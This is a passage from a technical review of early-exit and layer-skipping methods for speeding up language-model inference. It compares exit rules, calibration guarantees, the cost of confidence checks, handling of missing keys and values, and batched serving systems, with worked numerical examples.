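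They summarise each model in an early-exit adaptability score. For an exit at layer ℓ of L, the share of layers skipped is w = (L − ℓ)/L. The similarity S is the cosine between the layer's output and the last layer's, which they rescale linearly to a number S̃ between 0 and 1. The score of the layer is

A = S̃^α × w^(1−α),

and the model's score is the average of A over all layers but the last. The formula works with hidden states, logits or sets of top tokens, and Wei and colleagues chose logits because these had the clearest effect on accuracy. They give no value for α, which sets the balance between the two factors. With α = 0.5, an exit at layer 20 of 32 with a cosine of 0.6 would have S̃ = 0.8 and w = 0.375, and would score √(0.8 × 0.375) ≈ 0.55.

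This kind of score is hard to interpret on its own. With α = 0.5 and 32 layers, a model whose intermediate logits were identical to its final ones would score 0.67. A model whose intermediate logits had a cosine similarity of 0 with the final ones at every layer would still score 0.47, because S̃ would be 0.5 and the many skipped layers would raise the score. The published scores range from 0.35 to 0.59.

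The oracle test is more direct. For every new token, the model runs all its layers, and the raw unembedding turns each layer's hidden state into logits. The test then finds the first layer whose logits have a cosine similarity with the final logits above a threshold, and emits that layer's top-ranked token. A real early-exit system couldn't choose the layer this way, because it wouldn't have the final logits yet. Wei and colleagues searched for the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than about five percentage points.

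| Model | MMLU: accuracy, full → exit | MMLU: layers skipped | GSM8K: accuracy, full → exit | GSM8K: layers skipped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41% → 38% | 4.69% | 21% → 17% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 54% → 52% | 0.18% | 37% → 33% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama4-Scout | 76% → 73% | 0.32% | 85% → 82% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24% → 24% | 0.00% | 53% → 53% | 0.00% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% → 39% | 0.10% | 54% → 51% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
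| gpt-oss-20b | 74% → 69% | 7.26% | 61% → 57% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

On MMLU, Llama3-8B skipped the equivalent of about one layer every 17 tokens. The best result, 7.26% for gpt-oss-20b, would make generation at most 1.08 times as fast, before counting the time the readings take. Llama2-7B lost four points on GSM8K, about a fifth of its correct answers. Each dataset had 100 prompts, so one point is a single question, and small differences in accuracy could be chance.

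### Testing the conclusions

Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models are less suited to early exit. The Llama scores are consistent with this, falling from 0.52 for Llama2-7B to 0.46 for Llama3-8B. But in the Qwen family the score rises with each generation, from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B. The score also predicts results on the oracle test poorly. Qwen3-8B and Llama2-7B have nearly the same score, but Llama2-7B skipped 47 times as many layers on MMLU.

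They also report that larger models score higher, and suggest that early exit remains promising for dense transformers with more than 20 billion parameters. (A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model has many alternative feedforward networks and runs only a few of them per token.) Their oracle results include no dense model larger than 8 billion parameters, so this suggestion is based on the score. Hu and colleagues' figures instead indicate that predictions may settle later in larger models. On everyday language questions, the KL divergence of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models fell below half its maximum at 79% of the depth in the 1.5-billion-parameter version and at 95% in the 32-billion one, though the percentage did not rise steadily across the two sizes in between.

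The finding about architecture comes from one model of each kind. Similarity rose smoothly through the layers of Qwen3-8B, a dense model, and later in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Wei and colleagues judge Mamba-Codestral-7B, a recurrent model, the least suitable. These models differ in more than architecture, and another mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss-20b, which is one of the newest in the test, had the highest score and the most skipped layers.

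In Pythia 12B's early pretraining checkpoints, similarity to the last layer grew evenly with depth. By the end of pretraining, it stayed low through the middle layers and rose late. This is good evidence that training moves decisions towards the top layers in this model. A model that has not yet learned to use its upper layers loses little by skipping them, but its full-depth output is also worse, so early checkpoints aren't necessarily better candidates for early exit.

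In a comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, the tuned version's logits aligned later. Hu and colleagues' results show hardly any such delay in two larger models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. On every dataset, each of their two lens-based measures differed by at most one layer between the base and tuned versions. The effect of post-training may depend on the model or on how its developer tuned it.

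Qwen3-8B's similarity curves differed little between kinds of task. Wei and colleagues say that MMLU allows more skipping than GSM8K because slightly wrong probabilities are less likely to make a multiple-choice answer wrong. The other models that skipped any layers did skip more on MMLU, but Qwen3-8B skipped more on GSM8K.

### Why gpt-oss-20b comes first

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, November 2026) measured settling in six open models by agreement of the top-ranked token, also through the raw unembedding. Tokens settled latest in gpt-oss-20b, where half settled at 87% of the depth or later and 85% settled in the top quarter of the layers. They settled earliest in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where 33% settled in the top quarter.

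The two studies use different criteria. Wei and colleagues observe that the logits of gpt-oss-20b resemble the final ones from early on, while its ten top-ranked tokens keep changing. Cosine similarity can be high for reasons unrelated to the prediction. In the three-word model, the logits after layer 1 are (0.4, 1.2, 2.0) and the final ones are (4.0, 2.4, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.54. Adding 10 to every logit in both sets raises the cosine to 0.99 but changes no probability, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. The top-ranked token is still "the" after layer 1 and "Paris" at the end. If the logits of gpt-oss-20b contain a large shared component like this, its high cosine similarity is little evidence of when its predictions settle.

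It skipped 7% of its layers, which is compatible with late settling. The model has 24 layers, so a token that settles at 87% of the depth still leaves about three layers, or 12% of the stack. The other models' figures are surprising. Hu calculates that in the five dense models, the layers above the average settling point hold 7% to 24% of the parameters, with the largest share in the base Llama-3.1-8B. Its close relative Llama3-8B skipped less than 0.2% in the oracle test. Much of the gap probably comes from the exit rule. The right token can rank first at a layer while the other 128,000 logits are still far from their final values, and a rule based on similarity does not exit at such a layer.

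Hu's figures come from only nine prompts, without the chat format that most of these models expect. Under greedy decoding, the base Llama model fell into a loop, using just 45 different tokens in a run of 2,048. Repeated text is easy to predict, which may have made the model's predictions settle earlier. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-20b also repeated itself heavily and its predictions settled latest.

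Neither study sets a limit on what a better exit head could do, because both read the layers through the raw unembedding. In Yom Din and colleagues' experiment, a linear map more than doubled the number of layers that GPT-2 could skip. The River-LLM paper, which uses a different exit head, reports a higher estimate than Wei and colleagues. Training the model itself for early exit also helps: a version of Llama3-8B trained this way scores 0.54 on Wei and colleagues' scale, against 0.46 for the original. The oracle test does show that adding early exit to a modern model not trained for it, with the raw unembedding and a similarity threshold, saves almost nothing. Even if a system could skip the full 24% of parameters in Hu's most favourable case, generation would be at most about 1.3 times as fast, and the system would have to detect each settled prediction without running the layers that confirm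 it.

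## How can a model tell that it may stop early?

Outside an oracle test, a system needs an exit rule, which estimates from the layers already run whether the current guess would survive the rest. Most rules compute a score cₖ after layer k, known as a confidence score, and exit at the first layer where

cₖ ≥ λ.

The threshold λ lies between 0 and 1. Lowering it skips more layers but lets through more wrong tokens.

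### The rules

The simplest score is the highest probability in the reading at layer k. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) uses it in a method against misleading prompts. Another rule uses the gap between the two highest probabilities. A third uses entropy, −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), and the model exits when it falls below a threshold.

These rules can disagree. Suppose one reading gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, while another gives one token 0.50 and spreads the rest evenly over 500 tokens. The highest probability is the same in both. The gap between the top two probabilities is 0.01 in the first reading and 0.499 in the second, so the second looks safer by that measure. Entropy favors the first, at 1.1 bits versus 5.5. With greedy decoding the gap is more relevant, because a small change in a later layer could reverse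 a near tie.

Other rules don't use token probabilities. One computes the cosine similarity between hₖ₋₁ and hₖ and exits when the latest layer has hardly changed the state's direction. High similarity is weak evidence that the prediction has settled, because similarity tends to rise as the residual stream grows, whether or not the top-ranked token is final. Another rule uses a small classifier that takes the hidden state and estimates the probability that the current guess matches the full-depth output. Its training labels come from running every layer on example texts.

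A patience rule counts how many consecutive layers have left the top-ranked token unchanged, and exits when the count reaches a set number. A fixed schedule uses no test, and might, for example, exit after layer 22 for every second token.

### One token under two rules

Suppose an eight-layer model has to continue "The capital of Australia is". These are invented readings:

| After layer | Top-ranked token | Second token | Unchanged for |
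|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the, 0.30 | a, 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | Sydney, 0.48 | the, 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | Sydney, 0.91 | Canberra, 0.05 | 1 |
| 4 | Canberra, 0.52 | Sydney, 0.45 | 0 |
| 5 | Canberra, 0.70 | Sydney, 0.26 | 1 |
| 6 | Canberra, 0.83 | Sydney, 0.14 | 2 |
| 7 | Canberra, 0.90 | Sydney, 0.08 | 3 |
| 8 | Canberra, 0.94 | Sydney, 0.04 | 4 |

A rule that requires the top token to have a probability of at least 0.9 exits after layer 3 and outputs "Sydney". Raising the threshold to 0.95 avoids the error, but then the token never exits early. A patience rule that waits for two layers with an unchanged prediction exits after layer 6 with "Canberra" and skips the last two layers. If it waited for only one such layer, it would exit after layer 3 with "Sydney".

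In *BERT Loses Patience*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed the patience rule because a single layer can be overconfident. They tested it on classification tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, with a trained classifier after each layer of ALBERT, a compact version of BERT. On one of these tasks, the entropy kept falling through the last layers while the error rate rose after layer 10. With a patience of six, the model ran 1.57 times as fast and its average score over eight tasks rose from 84.4 to 85.1. An entropy rule made it 1.88 times as fast but less accurate than the full model. On BERT itself, the patience rule slightly reduced accuracy.

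Zhou and colleagues also derive a condition, for two-way decisions, under which patience improves accuracy. With n classifiers, a patience of t, an error rate q at the intermediate classifiers and p at the last one, it is

n − t < (1/2q)ᵗ (p/q) − p.

For n = 12, q = 0.2 and p = 0.1, a patience of four is enough. However, agreement between layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring layers read nearly the same residual stream and can repeat the same mistake. This happened with Pythia-6.9B's default answer of "positive".

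Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer takes almost no computation when there are only two or three labels. *DeeBERT* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2020) could therefore save up to about 40% of BERT's running time with little loss of quality. In text generation, however, each reading has to score the whole vocabulary, and a wrong exit affects every later token.

### CALM

In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) addressed both problems with a method called CALM. Their main model was an eight-layer version of Google's T5, which reads its input with one stack of layers, the encoder, and writes its output with another, the decoder. Only the decoder exits early. They fine-tuned the model separately for summarising news articles, translating English into French and answering questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. During fine-tuning, they trained every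 decoder layer to predict the next token through a shared unembedding, giving the higher layers more weight in the loss.

An oracle test showed how much a perfect exit rule could save. It stopped each token at the first layer whose top-ranked token matched the last layer's. On summaries it used an average of 1.53 layers out of eight, and the ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, was 38.24 instead of 38.32. Translation needed 1.3 layers and question answering 1.2. (For the keys and values of skipped layers, CALM copies the exit layer's hidden state upwards.)

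This is far more than the fraction of a percent that Wei and colleagues could skip in Llama3-8B. The exit criteria differ, and CALM's intermediate layers were trained to make predictions. CALM's decoder also has an advantage because the encoder has already processed the whole input before the first decoder layer runs. A decoder-only model has no separate encoder.

Schuster and colleagues compared three exit rules: the gap between the top two probabilities, the similarity of successive hidden states, and a linear classifier with d + 1 weights, or 513 for this model. They also loosened the threshold as the output grew. In a separate experiment they changed one token and let the model continue, and the earlier the change, the more the final text differed from the original. Their threshold for token t is therefore

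λₜ = 0.9λ + 0.1 e^(−τt/N),

limited to values from 0 to 1, where N is the maximum output length and τ sets how fast the threshold falls. With λ = 0.8, τ = 4 and N = 100, it starts at 0.82, drops to about 0.76 at token 25 and ends near 0.72. With a constant threshold, attempts to skip more layers made similarity to the full-depth text drop abruptly by more than ten points. The falling threshold gave usable settings in between.

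### Choosing the threshold

*Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) notes that neural networks are often poorly calibrated and that larger ones tend to be overconfident. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that the guess is right 90% of the time. CALM assumes no fixed meaning for the score and finds a safe threshold by experiment.

The user chooses a tolerance δ and a measure, from 0 to 1, of how much two texts differ. For summaries, the measure is one minus ROUGE-L. A threshold is acceptable if the average difference between early-exit and full-depth outputs is at most δ. If reference answers exist, the user can instead limit how much worse the early-exit outputs score against them than the full-depth outputs do.

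The system then generates both outputs for n calibration prompts and tests thresholds from the strictest downwards. If Ê is the average difference measured at one threshold, then

p = exp(−2n × max(0, δ − Ê)²)

is an upper limit on the probability of measuring an average that low if the true one were above δ. The threshold passes if p is at most 0.05. Take 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.1. At λ = 0.95 the measured difference might be 0.02, which gives p ≈ 0.000003. At 0.90 it might be 0.04, with p ≈ 0.0007. At 0.85 it might be 0.07, with p ≈ 0.17. This last threshold fails, although 0.07 is below the tolerance, because a sample of this size can't rule out a true average above 0.1. The search stops there and returns 0.90. Stopping at the first failure matters, since testing every threshold would give a bad one many chances to pass by luck. If none passes, the model runs all its layers. Schuster and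 colleagues used a tighter formula for p in practice, but the procedure is the same.

With δ = 0.1 on differences from the full-depth text, the results were:

| Exit rule | Summaries | Translation | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between top two | 5.73 layers, 1.41× | 3.35 layers, 2.01× | 1.65 layers, 1.63× |
| Hidden-state similarity | 8.00 layers, 1.00× | 7.68 layers, 1.00× | 2.00 layers, 1.68× |
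| Linear classifier | 7.16 layers, 1.42× | 5.50 layers, 2.05× | 2.59 layers, 1.10× |

The gap rule used the fewest layers on every task. Its largest speedup was 3.53 times, on summaries, where it used 1.73 layers on average with a tolerated loss of 0.05 against the reference summaries. Hidden-state similarity often did worse than using the same number of layers for every token.

The speedups are less reliable than the layer counts. On summaries, the classifier skipped about a tenth of the decoder layers. That alone could make the decoder at most 1.12 times as fast, but the reported speedup is 1.42. The baseline may explain part of the difference, because it was the early-exit program with its threshold set to the maximum and still included the branching between layers. The timings also come from only 200 examples per task, processed one at a time.

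### What the guarantee covers

CALM guarantees that, with at least 95% probability over the choice of calibration prompts, the average difference from the full-depth output on new prompts stays within δ. It doesn't limit the difference for any single output. With δ = 0.1, one text in ten could have nothing in common with its full-depth version if the other nine were identical to theirs.

The guarantee also requires that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. A threshold calibrated on news articles carries no guarantee for legal contracts, and the guarantee no longer holds if someone fine-tunes the model or changes the exit head. The method for setting thresholds in *Performance Control in Early Exiting* has the same weakness, and the paper suggests updating the calibration continuously with fresh data. Even on familiar prompts, the guarantee covers only the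 chosen measure of difference. If that measure is ROUGE-L, one wrong digit in a long summary barely changes the score.

Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, offer a weaker guarantee that permits earlier exits. It limits the expected loss on average over possible calibration sets, instead of with 95% probability for the one actually drawn. For a loss between 0 and 1, a threshold passes if

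(n × Ê + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ δ.

With 100 prompts and δ = 0.05, the measured loss may be as high as 0.0405. Under the simple formula for p given above, 100 prompts would not be enough at this tolerance, even with a measured loss of zero. The weaker guarantee assumes that predictions improve with depth on average, which a user would have to check for each task.

*Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) objects that the CALM experiments used mainly small decoders and that calibration takes extra time. The calibration time seems minor for a system that serves the same kind of prompt many times, since it calibrates once. The reliance on small decoders is a serious problem, because the amount of computation the gap rule needs depends heavily on the size of the model's vocabulary.

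### What a check costs

In Llama-3-8B, one full-vocabulary check takes as much computation as 2.4 layers, judging by the number of weights used. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the unembedding has 4,096 × 128,256 ≈ 525 million weights. A layer has 218 million weights, about 42 million in attention and 176 million in three feedforward matrices of 4,096 by 14,336. In Llama-2-7B, whose vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens, the unembedding has 131 million weights and a layer has 202 million, so a check takes as much computation as 0.65 of a layer. A tuned-lens translator would add only about 17 million weights.

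Suppose Llama-3-8B checks whether it can stop by applying the unembedding after every layer, and a token exits after layer 20. Each layer has 218 million weights and the unembedding has 525 million, so the token uses 20 × (218 + 525) million weights, or 14.9 billion. Running all 32 layers and one unembedding uses 7.5 billion, so exiting 12 layers early takes about twice as much computation as running the full model.

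A single check after layer 20 is more promising. The total is 4.9 billion weights if the token exits there and 8.0 billion, including the wasted check, if it continues. Leaving aside reads from the cache, the check breaks even when one token in six exits.

CALM's gap rule also used more arithmetic than it saved. On summaries at δ = 0.1, it skipped more than a quarter of the decoder layers but needed about 2.3 times as much decoder arithmetic as running every layer. Schuster and colleagues point out that the next layer can start while the check is still running, which would hide the delay. This helps less when memory bandwidth limits generation, because the check and the layer compete for it. In Llama-3-8B, the check also reads more weights than the layer running alongside it.

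One remedy is to check less often. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) tests the entropy only every N layers, and chooses N on a validation set to give the largest speedup within an accepted loss of accuracy. A larger N reduces the computation spent on checking but can delay an exit by up to N − 1 layers.

Another way to reduce the work of each check is to consider fewer tokens. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning in Early-Exit LLMs* (2024) scores the full vocabulary at the second layer, keeps the most likely tokens and ignores the rest in later checks. In a 24-layer T5 trained for early exit, the last layer's top token was already among the top ten at layer 2 in 95% of cases on the question-answering task. With 64 candidates and a strict threshold, the method used a seventh of the arithmetic per token and the answers scored the same. However, the time spent on checks fell by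 only 17%, from 500 to 413 seconds over the test set, evidently because arithmetic did not account for most of that time.

Pruning also depends on the right token appearing early. In a T5 without early-exit training, that token climbed the ranking more slowly. In models like GPT-Neo-2.7B, whose early layers the logit lens can't decode, the candidate list from layer 2 would be useless. SpecEE, a system from 2025, avoids this problem by taking its candidates from a small draft model.

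Checking hidden-state similarity needs no unembedding. In *River-LLM*, Shen and Zou (2026) measured this check at about 100 microseconds in Llama 3.1 8B, well under 1% of the time per token. Their system can tolerate such a crude signal because it runs compressed copies of the remaining layers, with 4-bit weights, instead of skipping them.

### How errors accumulate

If each early exit agrees with the full-depth choice 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the probability that 100 exits all agree is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 98% agreement, the probability falls to about 13%. After the first disagreement, the early-exit text differs from the full-depth text, so even the full model might continue it differently.

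Stopping early can change the text without making it worse. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a concert "long and wonderful" instead of "wonderful and long", which differs at the first adjective but means the same. They also found that replacing one token in a summary with the first layer's guess did much less harm than replacing it with the last layer's tenth choice, because the first layer's guess was usually right or close. But in arithmetic, one wrong digit can make everything after it wrong.

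Shen and Zou's results show both effects. On GSM8K, a grade-school math test, Llama 3.2 1B left its normal layers after an average of 3.8 out of 16 and still matched the full model's next token 98.03% of the time. Answers average over 100 tokens, so by the same calculation at most about 14% of them would be identical to the full-depth text. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 29.3%, a loss of about one correct answer in eight despite the high agreement rate. Most of the correct answers survived a change of wording.

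### Do per-token rules learn anything about the token?

A trained exit rule can beat a random one without telling easy tokens from hard ones, by learning only which layers matter least on average. Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues tested for this in *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers* (2024), using OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer Meta model that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They gave each layer except the first and last a small linear controller that determines whether the layer runs. This is layer skipping rather than early exit, since a token can skip layer 10 and still go through layer 11.

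One version of the controllers received the token's hidden state, and the other received the same constant vector every time, so it could learn only how often to skip each layer. The hidden state gave no statistically significant advantage. In a second test, on a smaller model whose own weights stayed fixed, it helped only when about 16 of the 24 layers ran. Glavas and colleagues suggest that the task is too hard for a linear controller, which has to predict the effect of layers with thousands of times more weights than it has. They also note that earlier studies of trained controllers did not include this comparison with a constant input.

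They also found that, when the same number of layers was left out, skipping evenly spaced layers kept the final hidden state closer to the full model's than stopping early did. Early exit concentrates its error at the end, where the model makes its prediction. The comparison somewhat disadvantages early exit because it used the raw state at the exit layer, without a translator that could have corrected part of the difference.

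Choosing a depth once per answer would avoid a decision at every token. In an oracle test, Glavas and colleagues generated each answer with 4, 8, 12 and 24 layers, then picked the combination that scored best against reference answers for a given average depth. An average of 5.6 layers, or 23.3% of the model, matched the full model's ROUGE-L of 0.342. But the four-layer version, which the oracle chose for about 70% of the prompts, scored only 0.249 on its own. Part of the oracle's success is therefore luck, because picking the best of four attempts by checking them against the reference answer gives a higher score than the attempts get on average. A second oracle had the same advantage but could not move layers from easy prompts to hard ones. It did worse at an average of eight layers, so some of the benefit does come from matching depth to the prompt.

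Shen and Zou, by contrast, prefer choosing an exit layer for each token to using one depth for the whole answer. Their oracle exits at the first layer that gives the same token as the full model. On GSM8K, exiting per token saved far more computation than exiting per answer at similar accuracy, because a single depth has to be enough for the answer's hardest token. For Llama 3.2 1B, they estimate a speedup of up to 3.3 times with a 6% drop in accuracy, assuming that exit decisions and the handling of missing keys and values add no overhead.

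### Newer tests

Wei and colleagues also compared three signals in oracle tests on Qwen3-8B. When they used similarity of the logits, the model skipped many layers at a low threshold but with a severe loss of accuracy, and it skipped few layers at a high threshold. The other two signals, similarity of the hidden states to the final state and overlap between the ten top-ranked tokens, preserved accuracy at every threshold tested, but the model skipped hardly any layers.

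In *SPAR-K*, Huang, Chiang and Lee (2026) dropped the test for models that generate speech. These models alternate between text tokens and speech tokens, which a separate program turns into sound. About 80% of the tokens are speech, and many speech tokens sound alike. At layer 36 of the 40-layer GLM-4-Voice, trained exit heads matched the last layer's speech token only 46% of the time, yet an automatic rating of the audio was almost unchanged.

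Exiting at a fixed layer for every speech token still failed, because errors built up and the model often kept producing sound after its sentence was finished. SPAR-K therefore inserts full-depth tokens at regular intervals. On the 28-layer Step-Audio-2-mini, one schedule runs one token at full depth, lets the next two exit after layer 22, and repeats this pattern, restarting it with each block of four speech tokens. This reduced the average depth for speech by 11%, and the average score on four question and dialogue tests rose from 54.2 to 55.3. An entropy rule reduced depth by 6.9% and scored 41.5. On GLM-4-Voice, the entropy rule saved more layers than a schedule that alternates full-depth tokens with exits after layer 36. It also scored higher on the questions, with 52.9 against 50.8, but listeners found its speech less natural.

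For text tokens, by contrast, an entropy rule worked better than a fixed schedule. When Huang and colleagues let every second text token of GLM-4-Voice exit after layer 36, skipping only the last four of 40 layers, the average score fell from 52.4 to 18.4, and accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 44.9% to zero. With an entropy rule for the text and the schedule for the speech, the average score was 48.6 at almost the same average depth. So a reading at layer 36 does help to tell which text tokens can stop. This is compatible with the failure of the linear controllers in OPT, since the entropy rule used a trained head that made predictions over the whole vocabulary, which takes more computation.

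## Why does skipping layers save less time than it saves arithmetic?

FlexiDepth is a version of Llama-3-8B in which small trained routers let each token skip some of the upper 16 of its 32 layers. On average, a token skips eight. *vSkipper* (Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki, 2026) reports that the public version, run in an ordinary generation loop, produced 21% fewer tokens per second than the unmodified model when serving one request, and 14.6% fewer when serving eight at once. With one request, the routers took more time than the skipped layers saved. With eight, the system still had to run every layer that any of the requests needed.

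Unlike FlexiDepth, which computes keys and values even at the layers it skips, plain early exit leaves them missing and needs another way to fill them in.

### A token without keys and values

Suppose a 32-layer model exits after layer 12 at one position and after layer 20 at the next. Up to layer 12, the later position can attend to the earlier one as usual. At layers 13 to 20, the KV cache has entries for the prompt but none for the earlier position, because the system never ran those layers at that position.

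CALM handles the skipped layers by copying the exit state up to them. Each skipped layer takes h₁₂ as if it were its normal input and computes only a key and a value from it. This is exact for layer 13, whose normal input is h₁₂, and approximate for the layers above. In Llama-3-8B, a layer's key and value matrices have 8.4 million of its 218 million weights, so computing keys and values for 20 layers uses fewer weights than running one full layer. The 20 layers share the same input, so the system can also compute their keys and values at the same time. But each layer has to use its own matrices. When Schuster and colleagues copied the exit layer's finished keys and values instead, the ROUGE-L score of CALM's summaries fell from about 38 to 23.

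Copying the state barely reduced quality in CALM's T5, whose separate encoder always reads the input in full. Del Corro, Del Giorno and colleagues (*SkipDecode*, 2023) tried it in OPT-1.3B, a decoder-only model, on a task that turns structured restaurant data into sentences. At a target speedup of two, ROUGE-L fell from 68.7 to 35.8. They attribute this to damage to the model's representation of the prompt, which a decoder-only model keeps in the same cache. However, their version used hidden-state similarity to decide when to exit, the rule that did worst in CALM's tests, so copying may not explain the whole loss.

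Another remedy is to store h₁₂ and finish the work later. When the second position reaches layer 13, the system runs both positions through layers 13 to 20 together, which gives the first its true keys and values. Each position has then gone through 20 layers, but the chip has read the weights of only 12 + 20 = 32 layers, compared with 64 for two tokens at full depth. Recomputation can therefore save time even where it saves little arithmetic. If a later token runs to layer 32, every earlier position must also go through all 32 layers, and the system saves no arithmetic. Lorenc, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) build a model around this deferral in *N-vium*. Shen and Zou found that recomputation in an ordinary model added substantial work and disrupted memory access unless the system had special scheduling across several GPUs.

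The system can also stop the second position from attending to the first at layers 13 to 20. This takes no computation, but the second position loses the information those layers would have taken from the position immediately before it. To limit this loss, a system called D-LLM sets a minimum depth for exits.

Shen and Zou compared these remedies on Llama 3.2 1B at two matched levels of accuracy on GSM8K. Hiding positions required the most time in the model's own layers, because tokens had to exit later to make up for the missing entries. Copying the state was faster in theory than in practice, and it did worse than a fourth approach, which prevents missing entries by never letting a token go deeper than the one before it.

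### Exits that only get earlier

SkipDecode fixes the number of layers for each position before generation starts. The prompt runs at full depth. After it, the number of layers falls in a straight line:

layers at position i = (1 − tᵢ) × max + tᵢ × min,

where tᵢ rises from 0 at the first generated token to 1 at the maximum length. For a target speedup of two on the 32-layer OPT-6.7B, max is 22 and min is 11. All requests in a batch follow the same schedule, so none has to wait for another to finish.

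The method also skips lower layers instead of upper ones. With a budget of 12 layers, a token runs layer 1 and then layers 22 to 32. A later token with a budget of 11 runs layer 1 and layers 23 to 32, and all earlier tokens have cache entries at each of those layers. Every token still ends at the last layer, so the normal unembedding works on its output. The model has to be trained to handle the jump, and Del Corro and colleagues fine-tuned it on each task with the schedule in place.

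At a target of two, OPT-1.3B's ROUGE-L hardly changed on any of three tasks. On news summaries, it fell from 29.5 to 28.9, and at a target of three it fell to 23.3. In a sample summary at a target of five, the model repeated that a terrorist group "has been behind a string of recent attacks".

The speedup targets are ratios of layer counts rather than measured times, and the models often missed them. Texts usually end before the maximum length, so they never reach the part of the schedule that uses the fewest layers. With a target of a twofold speedup, OPT-6.7B used an average of 21.3 of its 32 layers per token on news summaries, which would make it at most 1.5 times as fast.

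The schedule assumes that later tokens are easier. Del Corro and colleagues support this with average losses, which fall as a text goes on. But the result of a worked mathematics solution usually comes last, where the schedule allows the fewest layers. The schedule also lets a new request join a running batch only if it is at the same position as the others, but a busy service admits new requests all the time.

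### Eight requests at once

If each of eight requests in a batch could exit at layer 12 with probability 0.7, independently of the others, all eight could exit there in 0.7⁸, or about 6%, of steps. In the other 94%, at least one request has to continue, and the chip has to read the weights of the upper layers for it. Letting the others stop saves little time, because reading the weights takes about as long for one request as for eight. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (Liu, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports that one step of Llama-2-70B on an NVIDIA GB200 took 25.4 milliseconds for 16 requests and 28.1 for 47.

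A request that skips a layer avoids reading its own cache there, which matters for long texts. According to *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026), one layer of Llama-3.1-8B reads 436 megabytes of weights per step, plus 2 megabytes of cache for each text of 512 tokens or 134 for each text of 32,768. If seven requests in a batch of eight skip the layer, the total read falls from 452 to 438 megabytes with the short texts, a saving of 3%. With the long texts, it falls from about 1,508 to 570 megabytes, a saving of 62%.

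Da and colleagues' system, vSkipper, takes this into account. Sorting tokens into those that run a layer and those that skip it adds 2.67 milliseconds to each step on an A100 chip. They estimate that, during generation, sorting saves more time than it takes only when the cache holds more than about 158,000 tokens across all the texts in the batch. Below that, the system runs every layer for every token.

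Some systems make the batch decide as a group. Miao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Inference Framework for Early-exit Large Language Models*, let a batch stop once every request had passed the exit rule at some layer, and then filled the cache by copying the exit states. With the similarity rule, this raised throughput on a 12-layer T5 from 1,118 to 1,403 tokens per second, or 1.25 times. (The paper also gives 1,778 for the gap rule, but calls the similarity rule the fastest, so one of its figures must be wrong.)

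Liu and colleagues tested group decisions on a larger scale, with 64 requests and a 40-layer Llama-2-13B trained for early exit with LayerSkip. The model could exit after layer 15, and they set the threshold so that about half of the tokens exited there.

| Who decides | Tokens exiting on GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy | BBH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 0% | 26.4% | 46.8% |
| Each request, run alone | 50.7% | 21.6% | 43.0% |
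| Batch exits if all agree | 0.5% | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| Batch exits if most agree | 83.5% | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| Batch exits if any can | 100% | 2.0% | 8.8% |

Waiting for agreement protects accuracy but almost never allows an early exit. Majority voting forced 17% of tokens on GSM8K to exit before meeting their own exit criterion, and the resulting errors then entered the context of every later token.

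### Regrouping requests by depth

DREX, a system by Liu and colleagues, never forces a request to exit early. A request that fails the exit rule pauses at the exit layer while the others keep generating tokens with the lower layers. Every few steps, DREX runs all the paused requests through the upper layers in one pass. That pass also fills in the keys and values for tokens that exited early, using copies of their states at the exit layer.

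With eight requests, an exit after layer 12 of 32 and an exit probability of 0.7, the best interval is three steps. All eight requests run in the first step, 5.6 on average in the second and 3.9 in the third, which ends with the shared pass. This produces 17.5 tokens for 12 + 12 + 32 = 56 layer reads. At full depth, 56 layer reads would produce 14 tokens, so the speedup is 1.25. In general, for an exit probability p, an exit at a fraction r of the depth and an interval of k steps, it is

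speedup = (1 − pᵏ)/(1 − p) × 1/(1 + (k − 1)r),

as long as reading weights accounts for all of the time. A single request with these exits would run 1.78 times as fast, and a batch that waited for all eight to agree only 1.04 times. The exits skip 44% of the layer computations in the first case and in DREX, but the time saved differs greatly.

To test the system apart from any particular model, Liu and colleagues simulated exits by randomly choosing 90% of Llama-2-70B's tokens to leave after a quarter of the layers. Pausing requests made generation up to 2.05 times as fast. The full system, which can also let a paused request continue from a provisional token and check it later, made it 2.22 to 2.24 times as fast when 40% of those provisional tokens were right. Skipping layers only for the requests that had exited, as vSkipper does, increased speed by at most 7%.

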